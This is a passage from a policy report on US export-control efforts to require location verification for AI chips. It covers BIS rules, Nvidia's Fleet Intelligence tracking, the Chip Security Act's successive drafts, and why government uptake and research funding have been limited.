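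BIS had a better opportunity in the United Arab Emirates, one of the destinations where CNAS wanted officials to favor chips with location verification. The Commerce Department announced on July 10, 2026, that it was easing controls for the country, according to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. The November rule then required licenses for the UAE, with an exception for deals that involve only certain preapproved organizations. Approving organizations by name gives some information about the buyer, but location checks would show whether the chips stayed in the buyer's country.

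The November rule was the largest opportunity. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the NSC had directed and written it. The NSC was also one of the three offices the White House had put in charge of exploring location verification, so it was in a position to connect that work to the rule.

The rule for data centers with Chinese customers applies at a threshold of 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each. National Law Review notes that the computing power may come from one site or several linked ones, and that chips already installed abroad can need authorization if their use changes.

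BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use if a data center refuses to provide the customer-screening records the rule relies on, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This gives honest operators a strong reason to cooperate.

The rule's exemption for buyers headquartered in the United States would suit location verification well. These buyers do not need a license for the five newly restricted countries, which include Malaysia and Thailand, but they must report monthly. BIS could require each report to include a signed location check for every chip. Inspectors would then have a reason to investigate if a chip stopped responding, and BIS can easily reach these buyers under US law.

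### Nvidia's tracking requirement

The most concrete step on location verification came from a company, Nvidia, which built a service that lets data center operators monitor the health and inventory of their chips, starting with its Blackwell generation. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, it did so while the White House and Congress were pressing for action against smuggling.

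On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the Fleet Intelligence service. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that the service verifies which chips a customer has and where they are, and already covers more than 100,000 chips. According to IANS, the requirement applies to "neoclouds," companies that specialize in renting out computing power for AI, and BIS will be able to use the results in audits. Nvidia also plans to visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

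The Commerce Department will therefore benefit from location verification without having required it. Nvidia presented the change as its own decision, made while working with Congress and the administration, so officials may have encouraged it privately. The company had another reason to act, because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to the Senate three days later about chips that had reached China.

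Huang's testimony also points to the limits of Nvidia's approach. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he acknowledged that smugglers had moved servers with Nvidia chips into China, and attributed this to sales further along a complicated supply chain, by "our customers' customers' customer." Nvidia can refuse to supply a cloud company that will not install its software, but it has much less influence over a shell company that bought its chips from a reseller, which is the buyer most likely to be smuggling them.

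Nvidia would also be checking its own customers. Because of this conflict of interest, CSET recommended using a third party certified by BIS. Without independent tests, auditors cannot know how far to trust a report that every chip is where it should be.

### Whether the agencies carried out the instruction

OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. That period ended in July 2026. In September, CSET still described location verification as a "key proposal" for strengthening enforcement.

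As of December 2026, the Commerce Department did not appear to have published a request for information, pilot program, guidance document or general license condition on location verification. However, BIS keeps individual licenses confidential, so some could include location requirements that outsiders do not know about. Officials may also have discussed the technology privately with chipmakers, and a few meetings with Nvidia would arguably satisfy an instruction to "explore" it.

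Commerce's exploration of location verification is better judged by whether it led to a decision. The department could have required location verification, rewarded exporters who used it, or rejected it and explained why, but it appears to have done none of these. Officials may have technically followed the instruction, but it remains largely unfulfilled in practice. It is harder to judge whether Commerce carried out the neighboring instruction to work with intelligence officials, because much of that work would be secret.

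Commerce could still reach a decision without a large research program. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million, and Fleet Intelligence gives BIS a working product to test. BIS is also accepting public comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027, so chipmakers and think tanks can propose location checks as a condition of the rule's exemptions before BIS revises it.

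## What Congress has proposed

The Chip Security Act is the main attempt to set a legal deadline for decisions on location verification, which officials could otherwise explore for years. Its sponsors have revised it several times since May 2025. It would oblige the Commerce Department to require some form of verification for exported AI chips and to study stronger mechanisms. As of December 3, 2026, Congress had not passed it, and none of its versions set aside money for research.

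In May 2024, a year before the bill appeared, a bipartisan group of four senators published a roadmap for AI policy that encouraged committees to consider whether on-chip security mechanisms for high-end AI chips were feasible. The roadmap had no legal force, and answering the question properly would have required research that nobody had funded.

### The bill of May 2025

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on May 8, 2025. A week later, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced an almost identical *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives, with three other Republicans and four Democrats as cosponsors.

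Their central clause gave Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every controlled AI chip before it was exported or moved to a new country or owner abroad. Commerce could require only "techniques that are feasible and appropriate" as of the day the bill became law. Pings would probably have qualified, but an enclosure still in the laboratory would not. The first requirement therefore needed no research and gave companies no reason to do any.

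By the same deadline, Commerce would have had to require license holders to report diversion. A company would have had to tell BIS promptly if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. This is narrower than the duty CNAS recommended, which was to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip changes hands. A seller that never checked on its chips would have no such information to report.

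The clause closest to research set a one-year deadline for an assessment of further mechanisms. Commerce would have had to examine:

- ways to prevent tampering
- workload verification
- ways to change how a chip works if someone has acquired it illegally
- anything else it considered appropriate

For each method, officials would estimate the cost, the benefits, any loss of performance, and any new security flaws. They would also estimate how easily an attacker could defeat the method and what it would cost to do so on a large scale. The last estimate would be especially useful because it would show how much the method would slow smugglers down.

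Commerce would then have had two years to require any further mechanisms it found appropriate, so new rules could have come up to three years after enactment, or not at all if it found none appropriate. Starting in the second year, Commerce would also have reviewed new mechanisms annually and recommended whether to loosen export controls for chips that had them. CNAS and Burga wanted the export rules themselves to loosen controls for such chips, whereas the bill would only have required Commerce to advise Congress.

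The bill also allowed, but did not require, Commerce to keep a record of where each exported chip was and who was using it, much like the registry IAPS recommended.

The two texts differed mainly in the Defense Department's role. The Senate bill required Commerce to carry out the assessments "in coordination with the Secretary of Defense", while Huizenga's text, which his office published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, left the department out. The Senate's wording would have given the studies a better chance of leading to research, because DARPA is part of the Defense Department, but it would not have required the department to pay for anything.

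### How the text changed

Over the next year, the House sponsors revised the bill to give companies more time and more ways to comply, and to give Commerce more discretion. Most of these changes were already in the U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Chip Security Act* (2025), a substitute text dated July 15, 2025.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. The vote was 42 to 0, according to the official entry reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* and to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from Bill Huizenga's office. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, which is not counted. The official entry is better evidence because it specifies a vote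 by "yeas and nays," which a committee records.

In June 2026, Huizenga proposed another version as an amendment to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| Provision | Introduced, May 2025 | Draft, July 2025 | Committee, March 2026 | Defense bill amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
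| What the mechanism must show | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Rule on reporting diversion or tampering | Mandatory, 180 days | Mandatory, 1 year | Mandatory, 1 year | Optional |
| Deadline for studying further mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years, after a first report at 210 days |
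| Further requirements, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |
| Defense Department's role | Coordinates on studies (Senate text only) | Not named | Advises on the first requirement | Advises on the first requirement and the studies |

The biggest change was in what counts as a mechanism. The original bill required companies to fit chips with location verification. The July draft would accept regular on-site audits, pings, or a certificate from an American company that all its chips were accounted for. The company would have to show that it kept continuous and secure control of the chips.

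Letting companies choose a method fits CSET's advice, but for now CSET would accept only pings and physical inspections. A certificate relies on the owner's word, which may be reasonable for a large American cloud company that runs its own data centers and has a lot to lose by lying. But if Commerce used its power to accept certificates from other companies it considered reliable, that would be a serious weakness, because a well-run front company also looks reliable.

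Audits have a weakness too, because the committee's bill describes them as "periodic", which does not mean random or at short notice (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman has no legal training, but the Malaysian smuggling case supports the objection, since the smuggler kept the chips in place until inspectors had gone. Commerce could fix this by requiring surprise visits in its regulations.

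Rehman also objects to the deadlines. The committee's bill allows Commerce two years for the assessment and two more for the requirement, so stronger mechanisms might not arrive until about four years after enactment. Rehman is right that this is a long delay for a technology changing as fast as AI, and would like Commerce to act well before the deadlines.

The longer deadline for the first requirement is easier to defend. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the government would need about a year to put ping-based checks in place, so a 180-day deadline might have forced Commerce to approve whatever companies already had. A year gives officials time to compare methods, provided they spend it on testing.

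Huizenga's June 2026 amendment would have Commerce make a first comparison of mechanisms and, within 210 days of enactment, recommend those that are effective, affordable and technically feasible. Commerce would propose regulations by day 270 and finish them within a year of enactment. If the president signed that text at the end of 2026, the recommendations would be due in late July 2027 and the requirement at the end of that year. Congress would get the first study of stronger mechanisms by the end of 2028, and any rule based on it could come as late as the end of 2030.

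The same amendment weakened the requirement. The committee's bill required the mechanism to verify, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether a chip had been diverted. Under the amendment, the requirement applies only as far as it agrees with Commerce's own recommendations. If Commerce did not want to regulate, it could comply with the law by recommending and then requiring very little.

### What happened to workload verification

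The May 2025 texts of the bill would have required Commerce to assess workload verification, among other methods. Huizenga's July 2025 draft appears to strike it out, along with methods for changing how an illegally acquired chip works, and the June 2026 amendment lists neither. Commerce could still study workload verification as "any other method" for preventing unauthorized use, but it would not have to.

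The goals of the assessment also narrowed. Originally, officials were to look for ways to "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorized use of chips, but under the June 2026 amendment their task is to detect illegal diversion. That leaves out the remote access that the November 2026 rule covers, because renting a chip does not divert it.

The amendment also exempts chips in the United States. The US government therefore could not use the Act to prove to a rival that American companies were obeying an agreement on AI training, since most of those companies' chips would be in the country. The sponsors, like the White House in its AI Action Plan, addressed only export enforcement.

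### The limit on kill switches

In the July 2025 draft, the sponsors added a *rule of construction*, a clause that limits how a law can be interpreted. Under this clause, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing would stop it from working outside a permitted area. The June 2026 amendment keeps the clause and adds that the Act does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

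The clause is weaker than a ban because it limits only what the Act tells Commerce to do. A separate line in the amendment preserves the department's other enforcement powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on export controls. Commerce could try to require offline licensing under that law, but chipmakers and foreign buyers would object that Congress had considered kill switches and declined to ask for them.

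The clause could reassure foreign buyers who share the fears that led China's internet regulator to summon Nvidia that same month.

It also reduces the commercial reward for research. Tamper-responsive enclosures and separate security processors are physical changes to hardware, so a company that developed one for location checks could not count on the Act to create customers for it. Commerce could still require a tamper-proof casing as one of the later enhancements, because the clause on hardware covers only location verification. But the rewards for that are years away and depend on officials' judgment.

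The June 2026 amendment would also let Commerce waive any part of the Act. Commerce would have to compare American chips with foreign competitors every year. It could grant a waiver only if the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, they conflict with national security interests, and Commerce has found that its existing powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips that lack the mechanisms. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice of a waiver, with detailed figures. The July 2025 draft required only seven days.

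### How close the studies come to a research program

Huizenga's June 2026 amendment contains a clause on research. Where necessary to speed up the introduction of better mechanisms, Commerce would have to "identify and support research activities". The clause gives four examples:

- updating models of how attackers might behave and which weaknesses they might exploit
- developing definitions and practices for tracing materials and data throughout a product's life
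- updating databases of existing practices for establishing trust
- developing ways to introduce mechanisms and share information without exposing trade secrets

All four are useful, and the work on attackers should come before any serious design. But a team could do all of them without building a prototype or opening a chip. The list is not exhaustive, so Commerce could use the clause to fund an enclosure and pay people to try to break it. Commerce could also decide that publishing guidance counts as support.

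The amendment would also require Commerce to identify research and development that would make mechanisms more robust, and incentives to promote it. Commerce would have to do this in the report due after 210 days and again in the later reports on enhancements. This could matter more than the clause on supporting research, because an official list of unsolved problems would strengthen an application for CHIPS Act research money, and DARPA could use it to write a call for proposals.

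The larger difference between these studies and a research program is that a research program would include testing. An estimate of what it costs to defeat a mechanism on a large scale is of little use unless someone has tried to defeat it. The amendment directs Commerce to consult chip companies, security experts, universities and federally funded research centers, which include the national laboratories. Those experts could tell officials how they would attack a chip, but the amendment provides no money for them to try.

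The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), projects that the committee-approved version of the bill would require 10 more employees at BIS. At an average of $240,000 each a year, including benefits, they would cost $12 million between 2026 and 2031. They would finish the regulations, process license applications, find exporters who lack licenses, and write the reports to Congress. The estimate includes no laboratory work.

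The 10 employees would cost about $7 million over three years, compared with the $30 million that IFP proposes for a prototype. The $7 million is uncertain because Congress would have to provide it in separate spending bills. If Congress did not, BIS would have to take the staff from other work, such as investigating smugglers.

The estimate also leaves out most of what the Act might cost chipmakers, including the cost of building verification into chips, which companies would have to pay. The Congressional Budget Office did not count new conditions on export licenses as a mandate on companies, since the law already requires the licenses and does not presume that BIS will approve them. It counted only the requirement that companies that don't need a license give information to Commerce, and expected this to cost less than $214 million a year.

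The sponsors of the 2025 bill argued in its opening clauses that better security could allow looser controls and larger shipments to more countries. The Congressional Budget Office, however, expected the Act to increase the number of licenses that BIS denies. Both could be true, because Commerce would deny more applications from companies that could not account for their chips, and might later relax controls for those that could.

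Committee jurisdiction may help explain why the bill includes so little on research. Huizenga's bill went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and Cotton's to the Senate Banking Committee because those committees handle export controls. Other committees oversee the agencies that would run a research program, such as the House Science Committee for NIST and the Armed Services committees for DARPA. Adding a large research program to an export bill may require another committee's approval, which can slow the bill down.

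The annual defense bill would be a better place for a research program, since it sets policy for DARPA. A short provision could direct the agency to start a project on tamper-resistant AI chips and authorize funding for it, but the money would have to come from an appropriations bill. The committees that write those bills often use the accompanying reports to tell agencies which projects to fund, so they could give DARPA or NIST a verification project without waiting for the Chip Security Act.

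### The route through the defense bill

Sponsors of contested bills often try to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law, because Congress almost always passes it. In August 2025, Huizenga prepared the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, a version of his bill for that year's NDAA. The Chip Security Act did not become law that year, and he tried again with the June 2026 amendment.

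The House passed its defense bill for fiscal 2027 on July 22, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). It is unclear whether the House adopted Huizenga's amendment. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries later said he wanted the final law to include chip provisions "in the Senate version," which suggests that the House version lacked them.

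In July, Senate leaders planned to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills in the defense bill's *manager's amendment*, according to a news report republished by Senator Jim Banks's office (*Tech*, 2026). A manager's amendment is a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill have already agreed on. But on July 14, Democrats voted against starting debate on the defense bill because they objected to the war with Iran and the size of the budget.

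The delay lasted for months. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the defense bill that the full House had passed with one that had cleared only the Senate Armed Services Committee. The delay may also explain why press reports disagree on how far the chip bills had got. On November 11, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate version already included all three, but two days later the news site Infobae wrote that senators were still considering whether to include them. Both reports would fit a package that the Senate's leaders had agreed on but the full Senate had not adopted.

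As press reports describe them, the other two bills would strengthen export controls without funding verification research. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over sales of advanced chips to countries such as China. The White House added provisions to that bill on Chinese access to American chips through overseas data centers. Enforcing those provisions would raise the same problem as the November 2026 rule. The MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling China the machines that make chips.

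Support for all three measures grew in November 2026, after Democrats won control of both chambers and news broke of a relationship between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company. The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it follows the law. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reported that the defense package was stalled and that leading members of both parties wanted it to include the three measures.

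On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). This removed a likely obstacle, because his committee had held Cotton's bill since May 2025. The Trump administration had advised lawmakers on some of the measures but had not endorsed any of the three as of November.

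Negotiations were still going on that day, and no final text was available. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said President Trump would have to sign the defense bill almost regardless of its contents, because he wants more military spending and money for the Iran war. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI and supports tighter rules, estimated up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. His estimate covers any of the measures under discussion, so the chance for the Chip Security Act alone may be lower.

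The Chip Security Act will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, though Jeffries, who has already backed it, is likely to be Speaker of the House by then.

If the final law follows the June 2026 amendment, Commerce will have a vague duty to support research. If negotiators instead cut the Act down to its main requirement to save time, the research clause is one of the easiest parts to drop, because no company or agency depends on it.

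### Bill Foster's plan for licensed chips

Bill Foster, an original cosponsor of the Act and an Illinois Democrat who used to be a physicist, told MIT Technology Review that he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Infobae. The bill would require licenses to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its license before connecting.

Foster's idea addresses a limit of the Chip Security Act, which would help officials find a diverted chip but would not let them disable it. If a ping showed that a rack of H100s had moved to China, BIS could investigate the seller and deny its next export application, but the buyer would keep the chips. Foster's license requirement could make those chips much less valuable to the buyer.

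The published description leaves open what "connecting" means. If a chip checks its license only when it goes online, a smuggler could link thousands of chips in a data center with no internet connection and train models there. The offline licensing that RAND proposed would avoid this. Foster would also have to decide who issues the licenses and whether American companies need them for chips in the United States.

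His plan would reverse the decision by the Chip Security Act's sponsors to rule out kill switches. Requiring a license for a chip to run hinders the chip's functions, even if nobody can switch it off remotely. Chipmakers that accepted the Act because of its clause against such mechanisms would have reason to fight the new bill.

Licensing would also make research much more urgent, because it needs stronger tamper protection than location checks do, and nobody has yet shown that a data center chip can provide that protection. A responsible version of Foster's bill would therefore fund tests first and let the requirement take effect only if a mechanism passed them.

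Foster is well placed to write such a bill because he sits on the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST. He could propose a research program in that committee, with a budget and a lead agency, while the export committees handle the requirement. In his reported remarks, he has discussed only the requirement.

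## Why government uptake has been limited

As of December 2026, the US government did not require location verification for AI chips, and it did not appear to be funding research on harder mechanisms such as tamper-responsive enclosures and workload verification. There are six plausible explanations, some mainly for the lack of a requirement and others for the apparent lack of research funding.

### The most popular feature looked ready

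Legislators have little reason to fund research on a technology they think already works. They are more likely to set a deadline for using it, as the sponsors of the Chip Security Act did. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the sponsors said when they introduced the bill in May 2025 that the technology to carry it out existed. Reuters had earlier reported that a bill Representative Bill Foster was preparing would give the Commerce Department six months to write the regulations.

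The sponsors had reason to be confident. Reuters's sources said Google already tracked the location of AI chips in its data centers. IAPS had called timing a chip's replies the most promising method, and researchers had demonstrated it on the H100. Transformer cited an IAPS estimate that a full rollout could take as little as six months.

The cost also looked low, though higher than supporters sometimes suggest. Transformer reports that the IAPS figure of under $1 million covers only the firmware update, and that IAPS estimates the checks would also need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher sum would be about 6.5 percent of BIS's 2025 budget. The actual cost could be lower, because the H100 demonstration ran on Google's existing cloud servers.

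The bill reflects this confidence. CSIS notes that its sponsors put off the more invasive mechanisms until after a feasibility study. The bill therefore sets a deadline for location verification but requires only a report on the mechanisms that most needed research.

Supporters of the bill came from groups that often disagree about AI. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, backed it as a practical way to find out where chips go. So did the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Both could easily support a rule against smuggling, but workload verification, which is linked to international agreements, might have divided them.

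This explains how Congress approached the problem, but not the Commerce Department's inaction. If location checks were cheap and nearly ready, Commerce could have run a pilot without waiting for a law, especially once the White House asked it to explore the technology. There is also no evidence that the sponsors would have funded research on the harder mechanisms if location verification had looked less ready.

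### Chipmakers resisted the requirement

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia and AMD, has opposed the bill since its early months. In July 2025 it joined other trade groups in a letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that called the tracking requirements "burdensome," according to Transformer. The groups wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress passed anything. In March 2026 the SIA described the bill's mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

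Foster described a very different private conversation to MIT Technology Review in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, he said Nvidia representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. Infobae reports that Foster did not ask why the company had not adopted tracking voluntarily.

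Foster is a cosponsor with an interest in showing that his bill would work, but other evidence supports the substance of what he said. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, a copy of a Reuters story from December 2025, describes optional software that Nvidia had already built and shown privately. The software would indicate which country a chip was in.

The SIA called the method new, "untested" and "potentially infeasible." It was new to export enforcement, though not to computing. "Untested" was fair if it meant that nobody had tried the method on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners were trying to cheat. "Potentially infeasible" is the hardest claim to defend, since Nvidia, the association's best-known member, had a working version three months earlier. But the SIA also represents other companies, and some of them may have been further behind.

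Supporters of the bill suspect a commercial motive. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. A chipmaker earns the same money whether a chip stays in Malaysia or moves to China, but smuggling also leads governments to close whole markets. Nvidia warned in July 2026 that the planned limits on Southeast Asia could have "a material impact on our business," according to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard. A company in that position has a reason to accept verification if it keeps the market open.

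The industry was also divided. In June 2026 the SIA was still warning against "complex, costly, and unproven security features," while other companies signed a letter supporting the bill, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. One signatory, GeoComply, verifies the location of internet users and could gain customers from the requirement.

The opposition's effect is harder to show. The sponsors doubled the first deadline, from 180 days to a year, in a draft dated the same month as the trade groups' letter. Rehman assumes that pressure from the SIA was the main cause but offers no evidence, and the sponsors may have accepted that a year was more realistic. The committee then approved the bill with no votes against it in March 2026, the month of the SIA's strongest criticism.

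Opposition to a requirement also does not explain the lack of research. The trade groups had asked for a technical review, and the government could have funded one. The Action Fund calls the request a delaying tactic, because the groups wanted proof that the technology worked at a global scale before anyone could deploy it at that scale. That is a good reason not to make legislation wait for the review, but testing and legislation could have gone ahead together.

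### The fear of back doors

Critics of chip verification most often compare it to the Clipper chip, a National Security Agency encryption device. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy group that opposes encryption back doors, the agency developed the chip in 1993, and each device created a special field that gave law enforcement access to its communications. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in 1994. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip, and political support collapsed.

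The researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the Clipper chip's law enforcement access field, so that their encryption still worked but officials couldn't decrypt it. The center instead describes the flaw as one that let unauthorized people in. Clipper is therefore also a warning about owners who cheat, and a location check has to work against such owners too.

The center objects to the Chip Security Act mainly because the same chips go to American and allied customers. An attacker who found a weakness in the location feature might learn where the US military keeps its chips, or use the feature to disrupt them. Older chips would keep any weakness while they stayed in use. The May 2025 bill also directed officials to study ways to change how an illegally acquired chip works. The center saw this as a step toward a kill switch, which could endanger lives if the chips ran hospital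 equipment or critical infrastructure.

The issue became more urgent for Nvidia at the end of July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia replied that its products had none. According to Taipei Times (2025), it also said that putting back doors and kill switches in chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." Export Compliance Daily (2025) quotes the company as saying there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor."

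The Action Fund responds that a location ping would be neither secret nor a backdoor. The owner would install the software openly, and it would use the channel through which chips already prove their identity. The software could not read the owner's data or stop the chip from working. Companies would hold the location data and tell the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Nvidia already collects more revealing information, such as power use, from customers who want it to monitor their chips.

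This is a good answer for pings, but the Action Fund overstates two points. It claims that pings locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). For that precision, the chip would have to reply within 0.8 milliseconds, given the speed of light in fiber, so every data center would need a landmark nearby. The Action Fund also claims that the bill forbids kill switches, but the text states only that the Act does not direct Commerce to require them.

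Some technology policy experts objected even to a location requirement, according to Export Compliance Daily. They said it would probably raise major privacy concerns among customers and could eventually lead to more intrusive mechanisms. The worry about further controls was reasonable, since Foster supported location checks and also planned a bill requiring chips to verify a license.

The legislation reflects the fear of back doors. The July 2025 draft added the clause on kill switches and appears to drop the studies of workload verification and of ways to change how chips work. The sponsors were probably responding to critics in the United States, though none of the drafts gives a reason. China's complaint cannot have caused the changes, because the draft is dated about two weeks before the summons.

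The same fear may have discouraged research. A program on chips that run only with a license would have invited comparisons with the Clipper chip. But there is no evidence that any official considered such a program and rejected it for this reason. A program on enclosures that reveal tampering but don't restrict a chip's use would also have been much easier to defend.

### Export policy changed direction

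Location verification is most useful to a government that wants to keep AI chips out of China. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that this context "may not exist for much longer." Chris Miller, who wrote the book *Chip War*, told the same publication that the White House had begun to put more weight on American chipmakers' market share.

The US government has less reason to spend money tracking smuggled chips when it allows large sales to China. In January 2026 BIS made it easier to sell chips such as the H200 there. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, according to licensing records released by the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and reported in RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales*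 (2026). That is more than six times CNAS's median estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024.

Despite the approvals, Nvidia has confirmed that it stopped shipping H200s to China, and in August 2026 it put its data center revenue there at near zero. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained banned, and smugglers still wanted them. In September 2026 C4ADS was still mapping active routes into China and the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer.

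The administration also tightened controls elsewhere by prosecuting smugglers, extending licensing to more countries and restricting remote access. These measures suggest that officials still wanted to keep chips from China.

The change of policy can help explain why Commerce did so little with the White House's request, but not why earlier officials did nothing with the think tanks' proposals. CNAS called for a government research effort in January 2024, when the Biden administration was still adding controls, and no program followed that year.

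Looser export controls could also have increased demand for verification, because the administration could have required security features in exchange for the added market access. Instead, it took a share of the revenue from sales.

### The likely hosts were in disarray

Natcast closed in 2025 and NIST's chip research office lost much of its staff, so two of the organizations that CNAS had counted on could do little new work. The people who would have received a proposal for tamper-proof enclosures were losing their jobs or rewriting the office's rules.

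Neither organization is reported to have had a verification program that the disruption could have stopped. CNAS suggested one to Natcast only in December 2024, and the Commerce Department began withholding approvals soon afterward. At most, the disruption removed a possible host before it had decided on the proposal.

DARPA's record suggests that disruption was not the main obstacle. The agency kept starting programs throughout this period, and CNAS's proposals had included it from the beginning, so it was an obvious place for the work to continue. It chose instead to study the security of AI models, as the White House had asked.

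### No agency owns the problem

No agency has chip verification as its main task, though it is a small part of the work of several. BIS, NIST and DARPA each have part of what a program would need. The AI Action Plan did not change this, because it split location verification among three offices and did not assign workload verification to any office.

The White House sought more money for enforcement, requesting $313 million for BIS in fiscal 2026, nearly two-thirds more than the 2025 budget that CNAS reported. IAPS urged Congress to approve the request. A larger BIS could hire more inspectors and might buy a location system, but it would still be poorly suited to employing engineers who build tamper-proof enclosures.

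This explanation fits more of the facts than the others. It accounts for the limited uptake in 2024 as well as in 2025 and 2026, and for DARPA's limited uptake, which disruption does not explain. It is also consistent with the quick start of DARPA's program on AI models, which had a single lead agency, though DARPA had its own reasons for starting it.

There is still only circumstantial evidence that uptake has been limited because no agency is responsible for verification. No official has said publicly that verification was another agency's job. Agencies may have reviewed the proposals and judged them premature, and some work may be classified. The lack of a responsible agency may itself result from low demand, because a president who wanted a program badly enough could quickly assign it to one.

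### How strong the evidence is

The table ranks the explanations from best to worst supported. The ranking is a judgment about the evidence, so an explanation near the bottom could still turn out to matter.

| Explanation | What the sources document | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification looked ready | The sponsors said so, and the bill sets a requirement before it asks for studies | That Congress would otherwise have funded research |
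| Chipmakers resisted | The SIA opposed the bill from July 2025 | That its pressure produced the longer deadlines |
| No agency owns the problem | Responsibility is split, and no lead agency or budget exists for chips | That a single owner would have started a program |
| Fear of back doors | The sponsors added a clause on kill switches | That the fear kept agencies from funding research |
| Export policy changed | Commerce approved large sales to China | That officials therefore cared less about location |
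| The likely hosts were in disarray | Natcast closed and NIST lost staff | That either would have run a program |

Location verification ranks first among the explanations because its supporters explained their reasoning in public and the bill's text matches it. The lack of an owner ranks third because the evidence for it is mostly what agencies did not do. It would rank first on the narrower question of why there is no research program, because each of the other explanations leaves out either DARPA or 2024.

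Chipmakers' resistance and the fear of back doors overlap more than the table suggests. Nvidia cited the danger of back doors in arguing against mandates, and it had a commercial interest in foreign customers believing that its chips had none. Some independent security specialists who had no such interest shared the concern.

### Nvidia's change of position

In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Transformer). In October 2026 his company, Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had. On December 3 Huang told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

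Nvidia's policy on tracking changed as well. In May 2026, it made its Fleet Intelligence service generally available for free (Converge Digest, *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, 2026) and promoted it as a way for customers to monitor the health of their chips. On November 30, Nvidia announced that overseas neoclouds would have to use the service to support BIS audits.

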